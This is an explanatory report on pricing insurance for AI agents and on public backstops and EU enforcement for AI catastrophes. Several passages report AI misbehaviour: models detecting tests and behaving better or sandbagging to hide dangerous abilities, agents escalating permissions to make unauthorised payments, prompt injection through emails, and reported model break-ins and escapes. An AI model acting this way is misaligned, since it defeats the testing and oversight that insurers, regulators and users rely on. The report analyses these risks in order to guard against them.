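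Insurers should measure an agent's exposure from records of its use. They often use a company's revenue or size, but a large company might run one agent that summarises documents while a small one runs hundreds that serve customers. Trout and colleagues would like developers and cloud providers to report usage to insurers, much as a device in a truck reports its distance and speed. These records could also show which model version the customer runs, whether its filters are on, and how often the agent moves money. Usage tends to jump when a company moves from a pilot to full production, so an insurer that checks only once a year could still be charging for pilot-level usage long after the pilot ended.

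The system factor depends on the agent's safeguards. Trout and colleagues give the example of defences against hidden instructions in emails and web pages. Some detect suspicious text, but a creative attacker can get past them. Others, such as a design called CaMeL, keep the user's instructions separate from the data the agent reads, so text in an email can't become a command. An insurer should charge less to cover an agent with the second type, although nobody has enough claims data yet to say how much less.

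### The premium for the invoice agent

Suppose the invoice company wants to insure an agent that pays all 200,000 invoices without human approval. The example leaves the system, sector and accumulation factors at 1 and adds a separate charge for capital.

| | Calculation | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of ordinary errors | $5,000 × 1/10,000 × 200,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected cost of a severe failure | $10 million × 1% | $100,000 |
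| Cost of capital | 8% × $2 million | $160,000 |
| Total before expenses and profit | | $360,000 |
| Premium | $360,000 ÷ 0.65 | about $554,000 |

The $2 million is the severe failure's conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average loss in the worst 5% of years. A $10 million loss occurs in one year in a hundred, so the average loss across the worst five years in a hundred is $2 million. The example assumes that investors want an 8% return on this $2 million of capital and that the insurer keeps 35% of the premium for expenses and profit.

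The $2 million of capital held for one policy wouldn't pay a $10 million claim, so the insurer needs other customers. With five similar policies, it would hold $10 million in total, enough for one severe failure. If failures are independent, the chance of two or more in the same year is about 0.1%, well below the 0.5% allowed by the common once-in-200-years standard. If all five agents run on the same model, their failures may not be independent, and the insurer would need a higher accumulation factor.

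The premium comes to $2.77 an invoice, more than five times what the agent costs to run. The company would still save money, because the agent and the insurance together would cost $3.27 an invoice, compared with $6 for a person. It would keep about $546,000 of the $1.1 million gross saving. Without insurance it would keep $900,000 on average, but with a 1% chance each year of losing $10 million.

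The company shouldn't insure everything, though. Covering ordinary errors adds about $154,000 to the premium, but those errors cost only $100,000 in an average year, and that cost varies little. If the company pays for them itself, the premium falls to $400,000, or 4% of the $10 million insured. That is within the 1% to 5% range quoted by Harbor, a Mexican seller.

The 1% yearly chance of a severe failure affects the premium more than any other input. In this example, each extra tenth of a percentage point adds $40,000 to the premium for full cover. The premium would be about $234,000 at 0.2% and about $1.1 million at 2.4%. At the higher premium, the agent would save the company little or nothing compared with paying people.

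### Discounts for safer systems

A company with better controls should pay less. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have long varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering safety reports. Malpractice insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for American anaesthetists who adopted practices that an analysis of past claims had shown to be safer.

A 40% discount would save the invoice company about $222,000 a year. To justify that discount, the company's controls would have to reduce the yearly chance of a severe failure from 1% to about 0.45%.

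A premium that varies with risk can give a company a stronger reason to be careful than having no insurance. A control that reduces the chance of a severe failure by a tenth of a percentage point would save an uninsured company $10,000 a year in expected losses, but it would cut this premium by $40,000. The company gets that discount only if the insurer can tell that the risk has fallen.

Insurers mostly give discounts for things they can inspect. In the United States, property insurers use a score for each town's fire protection that covers water supply, equipment and training. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar score for AI agents, based on the agents' filters, monitoring, test results and management. The fire score goes back to 1915, so insurers have had a century of fires to check it against. An early score for agents would instead mostly reflect experts' opinions about which controls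 work.

### What a clean test record proves

Tests could replace some of that opinion with evidence, but simple arithmetic limits how much. Suppose an agent has the same chance p of failing each test, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all n of them is:

(1 − p)^n

If an agent's true failure rate were 0.06%, or 3 in 5,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 5,000 tests would be about 5%. After 5,000 tests without a failure, an insurer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.06%. Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives approximately the same limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to AI and traces it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

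| Tests without a failure | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Failures at that rate in 200,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3 in 5,000 | 120 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| 60 million | 1 in 20 million | 0.01 |

The vendor would need about 30,000 error-free tests to support its claimed error rate of 1 in 10,000. After only 5,000 such tests, a cautious insurer that based its premium on all 120 possible errors would charge about $1.3 million, more than the agent saves.

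The last row covers the severe failure. A 1% chance in a year of 200,000 invoices is 1 in 20 million per invoice. Testing 60 million invoices at 50 cents each would cost $30 million. The insurer could instead watch 300 similar customers for a year, which would support the same conclusion if none had a severe failure. But some would probably change models before the year ended.

An insurer can start with a rough belief about the agent's error rate and adjust it after testing, rather than charge for the worst rate consistent with the tests. Suppose it thinks the agent is equally likely to make one error per 10,000 invoices or three. An agent with the higher rate is only 37% as likely as one with the lower rate to pass 5,000 tests without an error, so a clean record lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 27%. That reduces the expected cost of ordinary errors from $200,000 to about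 $154,000, and the premium by about $71,000. The tests are well worth running even though they don't prove the vendor's claim, because they cost only $2,500 in agent fees, plus the time people spend checking the results.

Test results are less useful for measuring rare failures. Kaur considers a model that passes AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, without a single failure. This is good evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 100. But a model that fails once in 1,000 requests is 77% as likely to pass as one that fails once in 2,000, so passing barely helps to tell them apart.

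Kaur proposes using tests that better separate safe systems from unsafe ones, instead of running more of the same tests. Suppose a skilled team of attackers would break 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to break a system, that single result provides about as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a 1-in-1,000 failure. These figures are illustrative, and measuring them for a real team would require systems already known to be safe or unsafe. They still suggest that an insurer worried about severe failures should pay for a few good attackers before paying for millions of test invoices. The insurer would then have to turn the attackers' result into a yearly probability, and there is no standard way to do that.

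### What counts as a test

All of this assumes that the tests are independent. A vendor that runs 50 invoices through its agent 100 times each can report 5,000 tests. But if the agent always handles the same invoice the same way, only 50 of those tests are independent, and the true error rate could be as high as 6%.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how AI developers report results of zero or nearly zero. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, and an Anthropic result counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither figure can be put directly into the formula, which assumes independent tests. A report of "0%" without the number of tests is even less useful, because the developer may have rounded it down.

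Severe failures may also take several steps. An agent might have to find a password, give itself more permissions, change a supplier's bank details and then make the payment. Developers sometimes test such a sequence by starting the agent at each step and checking whether it can complete that step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the agent never succeeds in these tests, what this proves about the whole sequence depends on whether the agent loses its progress when it fails.

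Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of completing each of four steps and makes 50 attempts. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, its chance of completing the sequence is about 1 in 2 million. If it keeps the steps it has already completed, the chance is about 1 in 600. From the same ten failed attempts at each of four steps, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues could be 97.5% confident that an agent's chance of completing the sequence was at most 1% for up to 169 attempts if it lost its progress after each failure, but for only 10 attempts if it kept its progress. An insurer should therefore ask whether an agent keeps passwords, files or notes between sessions.

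### When tests and real use differ

Even 30,000 independent tests can give the wrong error rate if they don't resemble the agent's real work. Suppose the trial uses only invoices from regular suppliers, and the agent makes one error per 10,000 invoices. In real use, 5% of invoices come from new suppliers, and the agent gets one in 500 of those wrong. The overall error rate is almost twice the rate in the trial, and ordinary errors cost about $195,000 a year. A larger trial with the same suppliers would make the insurer more confident in the trial rate without correcting it.

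As Anthropic has warned investors, an AI model may also notice that it is being tested. A physical product can't do this unless it is programmed to, as Volkswagen's diesel cars were when they detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. A model that notices a test might behave better than usual or, as Kaur notes, deliberately perform worse, which could hide a dangerous ability. Either would lead an insurer to charge too little.

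This probably matters more for unauthorised actions, which depend on what the agent decides to do, than for ordinary errors, since an agent that misreads an invoice number will misread it in a test too.

An insurer could add a charge for this possibility. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent behaves better in tests, and that in that case the yearly chance of a severe failure is 3% instead of 1%. The average is then 1.4%, which adds $160,000 to the premium. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reduce this charge, because an agent that recognises them would pass them all. Kaur similarly argues that if one decision by the model determines how it behaves in every test, all the tests together can't provide more information than that decision does.

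The analysis by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues has the same gap. It assumes that the agent is never more likely to complete a step in real use than in the test, and an insurer can't check this from the test alone. Records of real work would be better evidence, especially if the insurer can compare them with the test results.

### Pricing what the agent did

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses records of real work to price each run of an agent. The price depends on the run's trace, which is the log of every action the agent took, and on what the customer had at stake. A command that deletes a table does little harm on a test system but could be very expensive at a bank.

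The method scores each action for how hard it would be to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when in the run it happened, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused the loss. The first score multiplies all the others, so an action that changes nothing, such as reading a file, scores zero. A formula turns the scores for the whole run into a probability of failure. Multiplying that by the likely size of the loss gives the expected loss, and then:

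premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × CVaR

Here θ is a percentage added to the expected loss, and λ is the weight on tail losses.

In the paper's worked example, called DataSync, a coding agent has to fix how a program reads dates and then update a live database. It takes ten actions. For the six in which it only searches and reads, the estimated chance of failure stays at 4.7%. Editing the program raises it to 5.9%. The agent then updates the live database without a trial run, and the estimate jumps to 22.6%, before settling at 22.1%. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the CVaR is $18,327. Xu and colleagues set θ at 5% and λ at 0.3 and add $50 for administration:

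1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = about $12,324

Few companies would pay $12,324 to insure one database update. Most would do a trial run first or have an engineer check the update for $80, the price assumed in the paper. An annual premium would not show how much of the cost came from one careless step.

With the same settings, the formula would give the invoice company a premium of about $810,000, compared with $554,000 in the earlier calculation. Most of the difference comes from the higher charge for tail losses.

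### Compared with pricing by model

The simplest alternative is to charge every customer of the same AI model the same premium. Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches on 25,000 simulated runs, with customers ranging from analysts who only read documents to companies that handle payments. Prices based only on the model differed from the true expected loss by an average of $17,700 a run, compared with $569 for prices based on the trace and the customer. The average error for prices based on the type of customer and task, without the trace, was between the two.

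When all customers using the same model paid the same premium, those with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a run, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. In the simulation, the overcharged customers left, and the premium for those who stayed rose towards the cost of insuring the riskiest customers.

The model's name is still useful to an insurer. Trout and colleagues cite researchers who tried to extract copyrighted text from several developers' models. The results varied dramatically even though the models were similarly capable, apparently because the developers' safeguards differed. An insurer also needs to know which customers share a model to see how many claims one flaw might cause. But it couldn't learn from the name alone whether the agent summarises meetings or pays invoices.

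### How far to trust the results

The fall in error from $17,700 to $569 doesn't show that the method would work for a real insurer. Xu and colleagues had no real claims to test it against. Their simulation set each run's true failure rate, then generated the agent's actions from that rate with some noise, so a method that uses those actions was bound to do well. The comparison may also exaggerate the gap, because the single price included a charge for tail losses, while the error was measured against the expected loss alone.

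The paper also uses 1,000 real runs by coding agents, with losses that the researchers calculated rather than observed. The trace-based prices were again much closer to the target, even for types of customer that the researchers had left out when they set the prices. For financial customers, the average error fell from $6,080 to $1,890, although there were only 41 such runs. The rules for calculating losses were closely related to the ones behind the prices, so the result mostly shows that the rules are consistent.

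A harder test used the trace score to predict which of 5,000 real coding runs had failed. Given one failed run and one successful run, the score ranked the failed run as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A less transparent machine-learning model did so about 68% of the time. Failing a coding task isn't the same as causing an insured loss, but the results suggest that the method would rank real risks much less accurately than simulated ones.

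Xu and colleagues also had an expert check 300 of the labels that describe each run's risk and likely loss. The expert accepted 295 without changes, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the labels were already filled in, and people tend to agree with an answer in front of them. The expert fully agreed that the reasoning behind the loss made sense for only 53.7% of the runs, and partly agreed for the rest. Xu and colleagues say the review supports the labels but not the dollar amounts.

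Accurate prices might not keep the insurer in business either. With λ at 0.3, premiums covered claims and administration in only 23.8% of the simulated portfolios, assuming no other capital or reinsurance. Raising λ to 1 increased that share to 79.8%, but fewer customers would buy at those prices. The DataSync premium, for example, would rise to about $25,150, or 86% of the amount at stake.

The method also needs a record of similar work. Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can price an agent only if it has a fixed job with limited permissions, because otherwise its past runs are little help in predicting its next one. The invoice agent would qualify, but a general assistant that can do anything on an employee's computer wouldn't. Even the invoice company has no traces to show an insurer before its first year, so the insurer would have to base the first premium on tests.

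Insurers could also let the price change as the agent works. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes pricing each action with outside effects before the agent takes it, and deducting the price from a fixed reserve. Paying a regular supplier might cost a few cents, while a first payment to an unfamiliar account might cost hundreds of dollars, which would give the company a good reason to have a person check it. But the company's insurance bill would then depend on the agent's decisions, and companies buy insurance largely to avoid such uncertainty.

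## Losses too large or too widely shared to insure

An insurer can charge every customer an accurate premium and still go bankrupt if they all claim in the same week. Insurance works because only a few customers have large losses in a typical year, so everyone's premiums can pay for them. That fails when one cause hits everybody, and an AI model that thousands of companies use could be such a cause.

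### A thousand policies and one faulty update

In a hypothetical example, an insurer sells 1,000 policies to companies whose agents all run on the same model. Each year the model's developer has a 1% chance of releasing a faulty update, which would cost each company $1 million. The expected loss is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million a year. In most years the insurer pays nothing, but in a year with a faulty update it has to pay $1 billion at once.

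If each company instead had its own independent 1% chance of losing $1 million, the expected loss would be the same. But the insurer would get about ten claims a year, and enough money to pay 19 would cover all but the worst year in 200. The table compares these two cases with an intermediate one, in which the customers are split equally among three developers whose updates fail independently. The last column adds an 8% return on the capital the insurer needs beyond the expected loss.

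| Cause of losses | Expected loss per year | Money needed for a once-in-200-years loss | Cost per policy before expenses and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent for each customer | $10 million | $19 million | about $10,700 |
| One of three developers | $10 million | $333 million | about $35,900 |
| A single developer | $10 million | $1 billion | about $89,200 |

Few companies would pay $89,200 a year to insure against an average loss of $10,000.

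Selling more policies doesn't help, as Xu and colleagues show with a simple model. In an ordinary year, customers' losses are independent, but with probability q a shared failure replaces them. As the number of policies grows, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the average loss per policy approaches:

q × (1 − q) × (S − I)²

Here S is the average loss per customer in a year with a shared failure, and I is the average in an ordinary year. The number of policies doesn't appear in the formula, so adding policies can't remove this part of the risk. In the single-developer example, q is 1%, S is $1 million and I is zero. This gives a standard deviation of about $99,500 per policy, whether the insurer has 1,000 customers or a million. If losses were independent, the standard deviation would be about $3,100 for 1,000 customers and $100 for a million.

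The insurer can reduce S by paying less per claim or by choosing customers who use different models. Insurers also usually spread the risk of disasters through reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer can cover both Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes because they rarely happen in the same year. Reinsurance works less well for AI. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that flaws in widely used models could cause losses in many industries and countries at once (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*).

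### How many companies share a model

Trout and colleagues base their claim that three providers account for over 80% of deployments on a report from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Anthropic had 40% of companies' use of language models through APIs (connections that let software call a model), OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, for a total of 88%.

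Menlo's figure is closer to a share of spending than a share of deployments. Menlo surveyed about 500 US decision-makers, weighted their answers by the scale of each company's applications, and compared the results with published financial figures. A bank that spends heavily on AI therefore counts for far more than a small retailer, although an insurer might have one policy with each. Menlo also has a stake in the result, because it has invested substantially in Anthropic, according to TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025). Another venture capital firm's survey, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, puts OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%, twice Menlo's figure. Both surveys have the same top three companies. Neither shows how many of an insurer's customers an OpenAI failure would affect, so the insurer would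 have to ask them.

Market share also overstates the risk in some ways. Each provider sells several models that fail differently, and Trout and colleagues note that most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps in an outage, but it can't undo payments the agent has already made to the wrong suppliers.

In other ways market share understates the risk, because companies that use different models can still share a weakness:

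- Three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on.
- One flaw in Salesforce's agent product, which researchers found, could have exposed customer data at every company using it.
- A single court ruling could make thousands of AI users liable for something they had thought was lawful. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring US liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.
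- Agents that deal with each other could set off a chain reaction, like the automated trading programs that have caused sudden crashes in share prices. Trout and colleagues guess that no more than 50 people in the world study such failures full time.

Faulty updates to ordinary software have already caused shared losses. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world, and Trout and colleagues put the US losses in the tens of billions of dollars. The closest AI example did much less damage. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found it sycophantic.

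### One large claim or 10,000 linked ones

An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* identifies him as Kevin Kalinich and gives different numbers, comparing a loss of $400 million or $500 million with a thousand losses at once.

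A shared model failure is hard to insure because insurers can't put an upper limit on the total loss in advance. The number of claims alone doesn't explain the difficulty, since 10,000 claims of $40,000 each would also total $400 million. At $1 million each they would total $10 billion, which Trout and colleagues think private insurers could still pay, though with difficulty. Leung and colleagues list six conditions for a risk to be insurable, including independent losses and a limit on the largest possible loss. A shared model failure violates the first of these and may violate the second. Leung and colleagues consider it the only new problem that AI poses for insurers.

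For now, insurers protect themselves by setting low limits and excluding failures at the model's provider. That exclusion is hard to enforce because the insurer has to show that the model, rather than the customer's setup, caused the loss. This could mean running the same inputs through the model without the customer's software and checking the customer's instructions and data. Neither side could prove much without detailed logs.

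The exclusion would also leave the invoice company uninsured against a failure it can do little to prevent. Because its vendor's liability is capped, the company would bear most of a $10 million loss itself.

### Where the $100 billion estimate comes from

Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years. Most of that cost would come from the reaction to the catastrophe, as insurers withdrew cover, investors sold, regulators imposed restrictions and companies stopped adopting AI.

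The estimate rests on an analogy with cyberattacks rather than a model of an AI disaster. Trout and colleagues cite two cyberattack scenarios from the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, the second written with Lloyd's of London. In the 2014 scenario, sabotage of a widely used database product silently corrupts companies' data, much as a faulty AI model update could. In the 2015 scenario, hackers black out part of the United States, at a cost of $243 billion, or over $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Insurers can't set a premium from either scenario because neither gives the probability of an AI disaster.

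The other comparison is with the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost about $150 billion in today's money, including about $56 billion for loss of life and property. Insurers then excluded terrorism from their policies. Airlines and builders were left without the cover their lenders required, so aircraft were grounded and construction projects stopped.

The 2001 attacks are good evidence that a sudden loss of insurance makes a disaster worse, but weak evidence for the size of the AI estimate. Their total cost was less than three times the direct damage, while the AI estimate of several trillion dollars is at least 20 times the initial $100 billion. The multiple could be larger for AI because so much investment depends on it, but Trout and colleagues themselves call for more detailed research on such scenarios.

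They expect private insurers to offer some cover for catastrophes costing up to about $50 billion and almost none for larger ones. Various people have proposed ways to pay for the losses insurers don't cover.

### A mutual owned by developers

A mutual is an insurer that its customers own. In a mutual for AI, developers would insure one another, paying regular premiums and probably extra contributions after a large loss. American nuclear operators have a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, that covers damage to their own plants. It works alongside an industry body that inspects plants and shares data on incidents, and safer operators get lower premiums. Trout and colleagues report that serious incidents have declined sharply since the industry set up this system after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

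Sharing losses can weaken each member's reason to be careful. In a mutual with five equal members, a developer that caused a $10 billion loss would bear only $2 billion of it. The other four would bear the remaining $8 billion, so they would want to inspect that developer and charge it more if it took risks. This monitoring is the main attraction of a mutual, because rival developers understand the technology much better than an ordinary insurer does.

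AI developers that insured each other through a mutual would have to let competitors see their models and incident records. A mutual with five members also can't spread losses very far, and all five might be short of money at once. Anthropic has warned investors that one developer's accident could hurt the others' business, and in a mutual that harm would come just as the others had to help pay for the accident.

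### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond uses investors' money to compensate victims of a disaster. Suppose a developer raises $100 million from investors and puts it in a trust. The investors receive interest at 6 percentage points above the safe rate, so the developer pays $6 million a year on top of what the trust earns. If an AI accident does more than $10 billion of damage within three years, the $100 million goes to the victims. Otherwise the investors get it back.

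Because the money is already in the trust, nobody has to worry about whether the insurer can pay. But $100 billion of cover would require $100 billion in cash. In 2025 the entire catastrophe bond market was worth between $50 billion and $65 billion, and most of it covered natural disasters. Investors like these bonds partly because a hurricane seldom affects the stock market. An AI catastrophe probably would, and investors would then lose money on their bonds and shares at the same time, so they would want a higher return.

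Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil suggest that the price of catastrophe bonds could show how likely investors think a disaster is. Trout and colleagues are sceptical because investors know far less than developers do, and somebody would still have to assess the risk before selling the bond. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

A bond also does little to keep the developer careful, because an accident costs the developer less once it has sold the bond. Investors would charge more for the next bond if they noticed that the developer had become careless, but they might not notice.

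### Compulsory insurance

Governments could require companies to have insurance before they release or use certain AI systems. In 1927, Massachusetts became the first US state to require drivers to buy insurance. An AI company would pay the premium and pass some of it on to customers. A careless company would pay more, or find no insurer and have to stop releasing or using the system.

Compulsory insurance can be a powerful form of control. According to CSIS, nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance. When the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for Iranian oil in 2012, Iran's exports collapsed.

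Setting the required amount of insurance is difficult. According to Hindustan Times, George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". A law that required $10 billion of private insurance would therefore amount to a ban. A $50 million requirement would be easy to meet and would help people with ordinary claims, but would do almost nothing about a catastrophe.

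### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Utilities wouldn't build reactors without insurance, and insurers wouldn't sell enough of it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divided the cost of an accident into layers. The amounts below reflect the 2023 and 2024 adjustments.

| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $500 million | Private insurers, from premiums that each plant pays | $500 million per site |
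| The next $15.8 billion or so | Owners of all the country's reactors, after the accident | About $166 million for each of some 95 reactors |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Trout and colleagues put the industry's share at about $13 billion, but that figure comes from a 2021 report. Their statement that the government covers the top layer is slightly too definite. The act limits the companies' liability to the first two layers and commits Congress to consider what else victims need, and Congress could require the industry to pay more.

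In a serious accident, the companies give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The industry layer has never had to pay, but it gives every reactor owner a reason to care how the others behave, because an accident anywhere could cost an owner $166 million for each reactor it owns.

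About $16 billion wouldn't cover the worst accidents. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a similar scheme for AI and introduce it in stages. With five developers funding the industry layer instead of 95 reactors, each would owe over $3 billion to raise the same sum, and $20 billion to raise $100 billion. Anthropic could pay that from its cash reserves, but a smaller developer couldn't. Foreign developers, and anyone who modifies a freely available model, might never join the scheme.

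### Terrorism insurance after 2001

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002 to bring back the terrorism cover that had disappeared after the September 11 attacks. Insurers must offer it to their business customers, and in return the government shares the cost of very large losses. In 2019 Congress extended the programme to the end of 2027.

Under the 2019 terms, the government pays nothing unless the industry's insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the covered types of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the rest, until total losses for the year reach $100 billion. For example, an insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in claims would pay the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all, and the government would pay the other $400 million.

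Insurers pay the government nothing in advance for this protection. After an attack, the government can recover some or all of what it paid through a surcharge on business policies, so other policyholders may bear the cost. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

This matters more for AI than for terrorism. The owner of an office tower can install barriers and hire guards but has little influence over whether terrorists exist, whereas an AI developer builds the system that might cause the disaster. The terrorism programme is therefore a better model for keeping insurance available than for keeping AI developers careful.

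### Whether a backstop subsidises risk

Suppose a developer has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The law makes it pay up to $16 billion, and the government promises to pay the rest. On average that promise costs taxpayers $84 million a year. If the developer pays nothing for the promise, it will sell its systems too cheaply and probably sell too many of them.

The developer also has less reason to prevent the disaster. A safeguard that costs $30 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But the developer itself would save only $8 million, so it doesn't buy the safeguard.

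Supporters of a backstop reply that the government already provides an implicit one. If a disaster ruined a developer and left thousands of victims unpaid, no government could refuse to help them, whatever it had said beforehand. An explicit promise at least lets it charge a fee and set safety conditions in advance. Trout and colleagues point out that the Price-Anderson system has earned the US government a modest profit. They also suggest that governments could share summary results from classified tests of AI models to help insurers set prices.

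The reply is convincing for a developer with $16 billion or less. Such a developer couldn't have paid for the larger loss anyway, so the backstop doesn't reduce its incentive to prevent that loss. The backstop would reduce the incentive for a developer that could pay the whole $100 billion, because it would excuse that developer from damages it could afford. Limits on liability should therefore rise with the developer's wealth.

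The fee also has to depend on what the developer does. A flat fee of $84 million would repay taxpayers on average, but the developer still wouldn't buy the safeguard. If the fee were $42 million lower for a developer that installed the safeguard, the developer would save $50 million in total and would buy it.

Governments aren't very good at charging such fees. The US flood insurance programme undercharged many homeowners for decades, and in 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt. The owners of a few very valuable AI companies would probably lobby at least as hard as homeowners do, and if they claimed that a 0.1% risk was really much smaller, nobody could prove them wrong.

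### Harms that money cannot repair

Insurance pays for losses after they happen, and it prevents them only if the price changes what someone does. In Xu and colleagues' data, more accurate premiums moved losses from customers to the insurer without making the worst ones smaller. On their 1,000 real runs by coding agents, reviewing or isolating the riskiest actions before the agent took them cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, although these were again calculated losses.

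Prevention can also make a shared loss smaller. In the example with 1,000 policies, the developer could send each update to ten customers first and wait a week. If the fault appeared in that week, it would cost $10 million instead of $1 billion. This doesn't work if the fault stays hidden until every customer has the update, so developers also need a way to restore the old model quickly. Trout and colleagues would add automatic "circuit breakers" that slow down large numbers of agents when something goes wrong, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge.

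Some harms are permanent even if somebody pays. Money can support the family of a person who has died, and the prospect of paying it can make a company careful. But a company cannot recall a virus that has escaped or a dangerous model that thieves have copied. Compensation has no role if a disaster leaves nobody to collect it. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against human extinction, but they think covering smaller disasters with related causes might help control the risk.

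A government could still estimate how much prevention is worth. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths, or about $104 billion at that value. This estimate ignores future generations and applies an American figure to the whole world, but it suggests that even a tiny chance of extinction would justify spending far more than any developer now spends on safety.

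Nobody can measure a very small chance of disaster from experience. By the rule that applies to clean test records, showing with 95% confidence that the risk per release is below one in a million would take about three million releases without a disaster. Insurers have usually made dangerous technologies safer by studying claims and changing their requirements, as they did with boilers, cars and anaesthetics. Extinction would allow no second attempt, so the safeguards have to be in place before the system can do that much harm and work the first time.

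## Regulators' decisions on who may sell and use a system

A government can insist on safeguards before a disaster happens by refusing to let anyone sell a system without them. The developer then pays for inadequate safety in lost sales, whether the regulator delays the release, restricts who may use the system or orders the developer to withdraw it. On average, this costs the developer:

expected cost = chance of losing permission × days off sale × revenue lost per day

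British operators of offshore oil platforms must submit a safety case, a structured argument that the platform is safe enough for its intended use. Neither the EU nor the United States has a general rule requiring one for AI models. Their regulators mostly act after release, when the developer has already paid for training and customers may already depend on the product.

### What the European Commission can do

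The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. These models, such as Claude, can do many kinds of tasks, and other companies build them into their products. The developers' duties took effect a year earlier. According to the Commission's guidance, developers of the most advanced models must notify it about them, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning dangers large enough to matter across the EU.

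Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether it complies when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the developer offers commitments, which the Commission can then make legally binding.

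The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine applies only if the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, for example by giving the Commission misleading information. The developer has a right to respond to the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

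The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the €15 million limit can be a much larger share of a company's turnover. It is 30% for a developer with a turnover of €50 million, although any fine must be proportionate.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two groups of requests. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

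In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the tests in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected European companies and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received their answers on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, says the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. Bloomberg's sources are unnamed, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission had not fined either company or restricted its models over the incidents.

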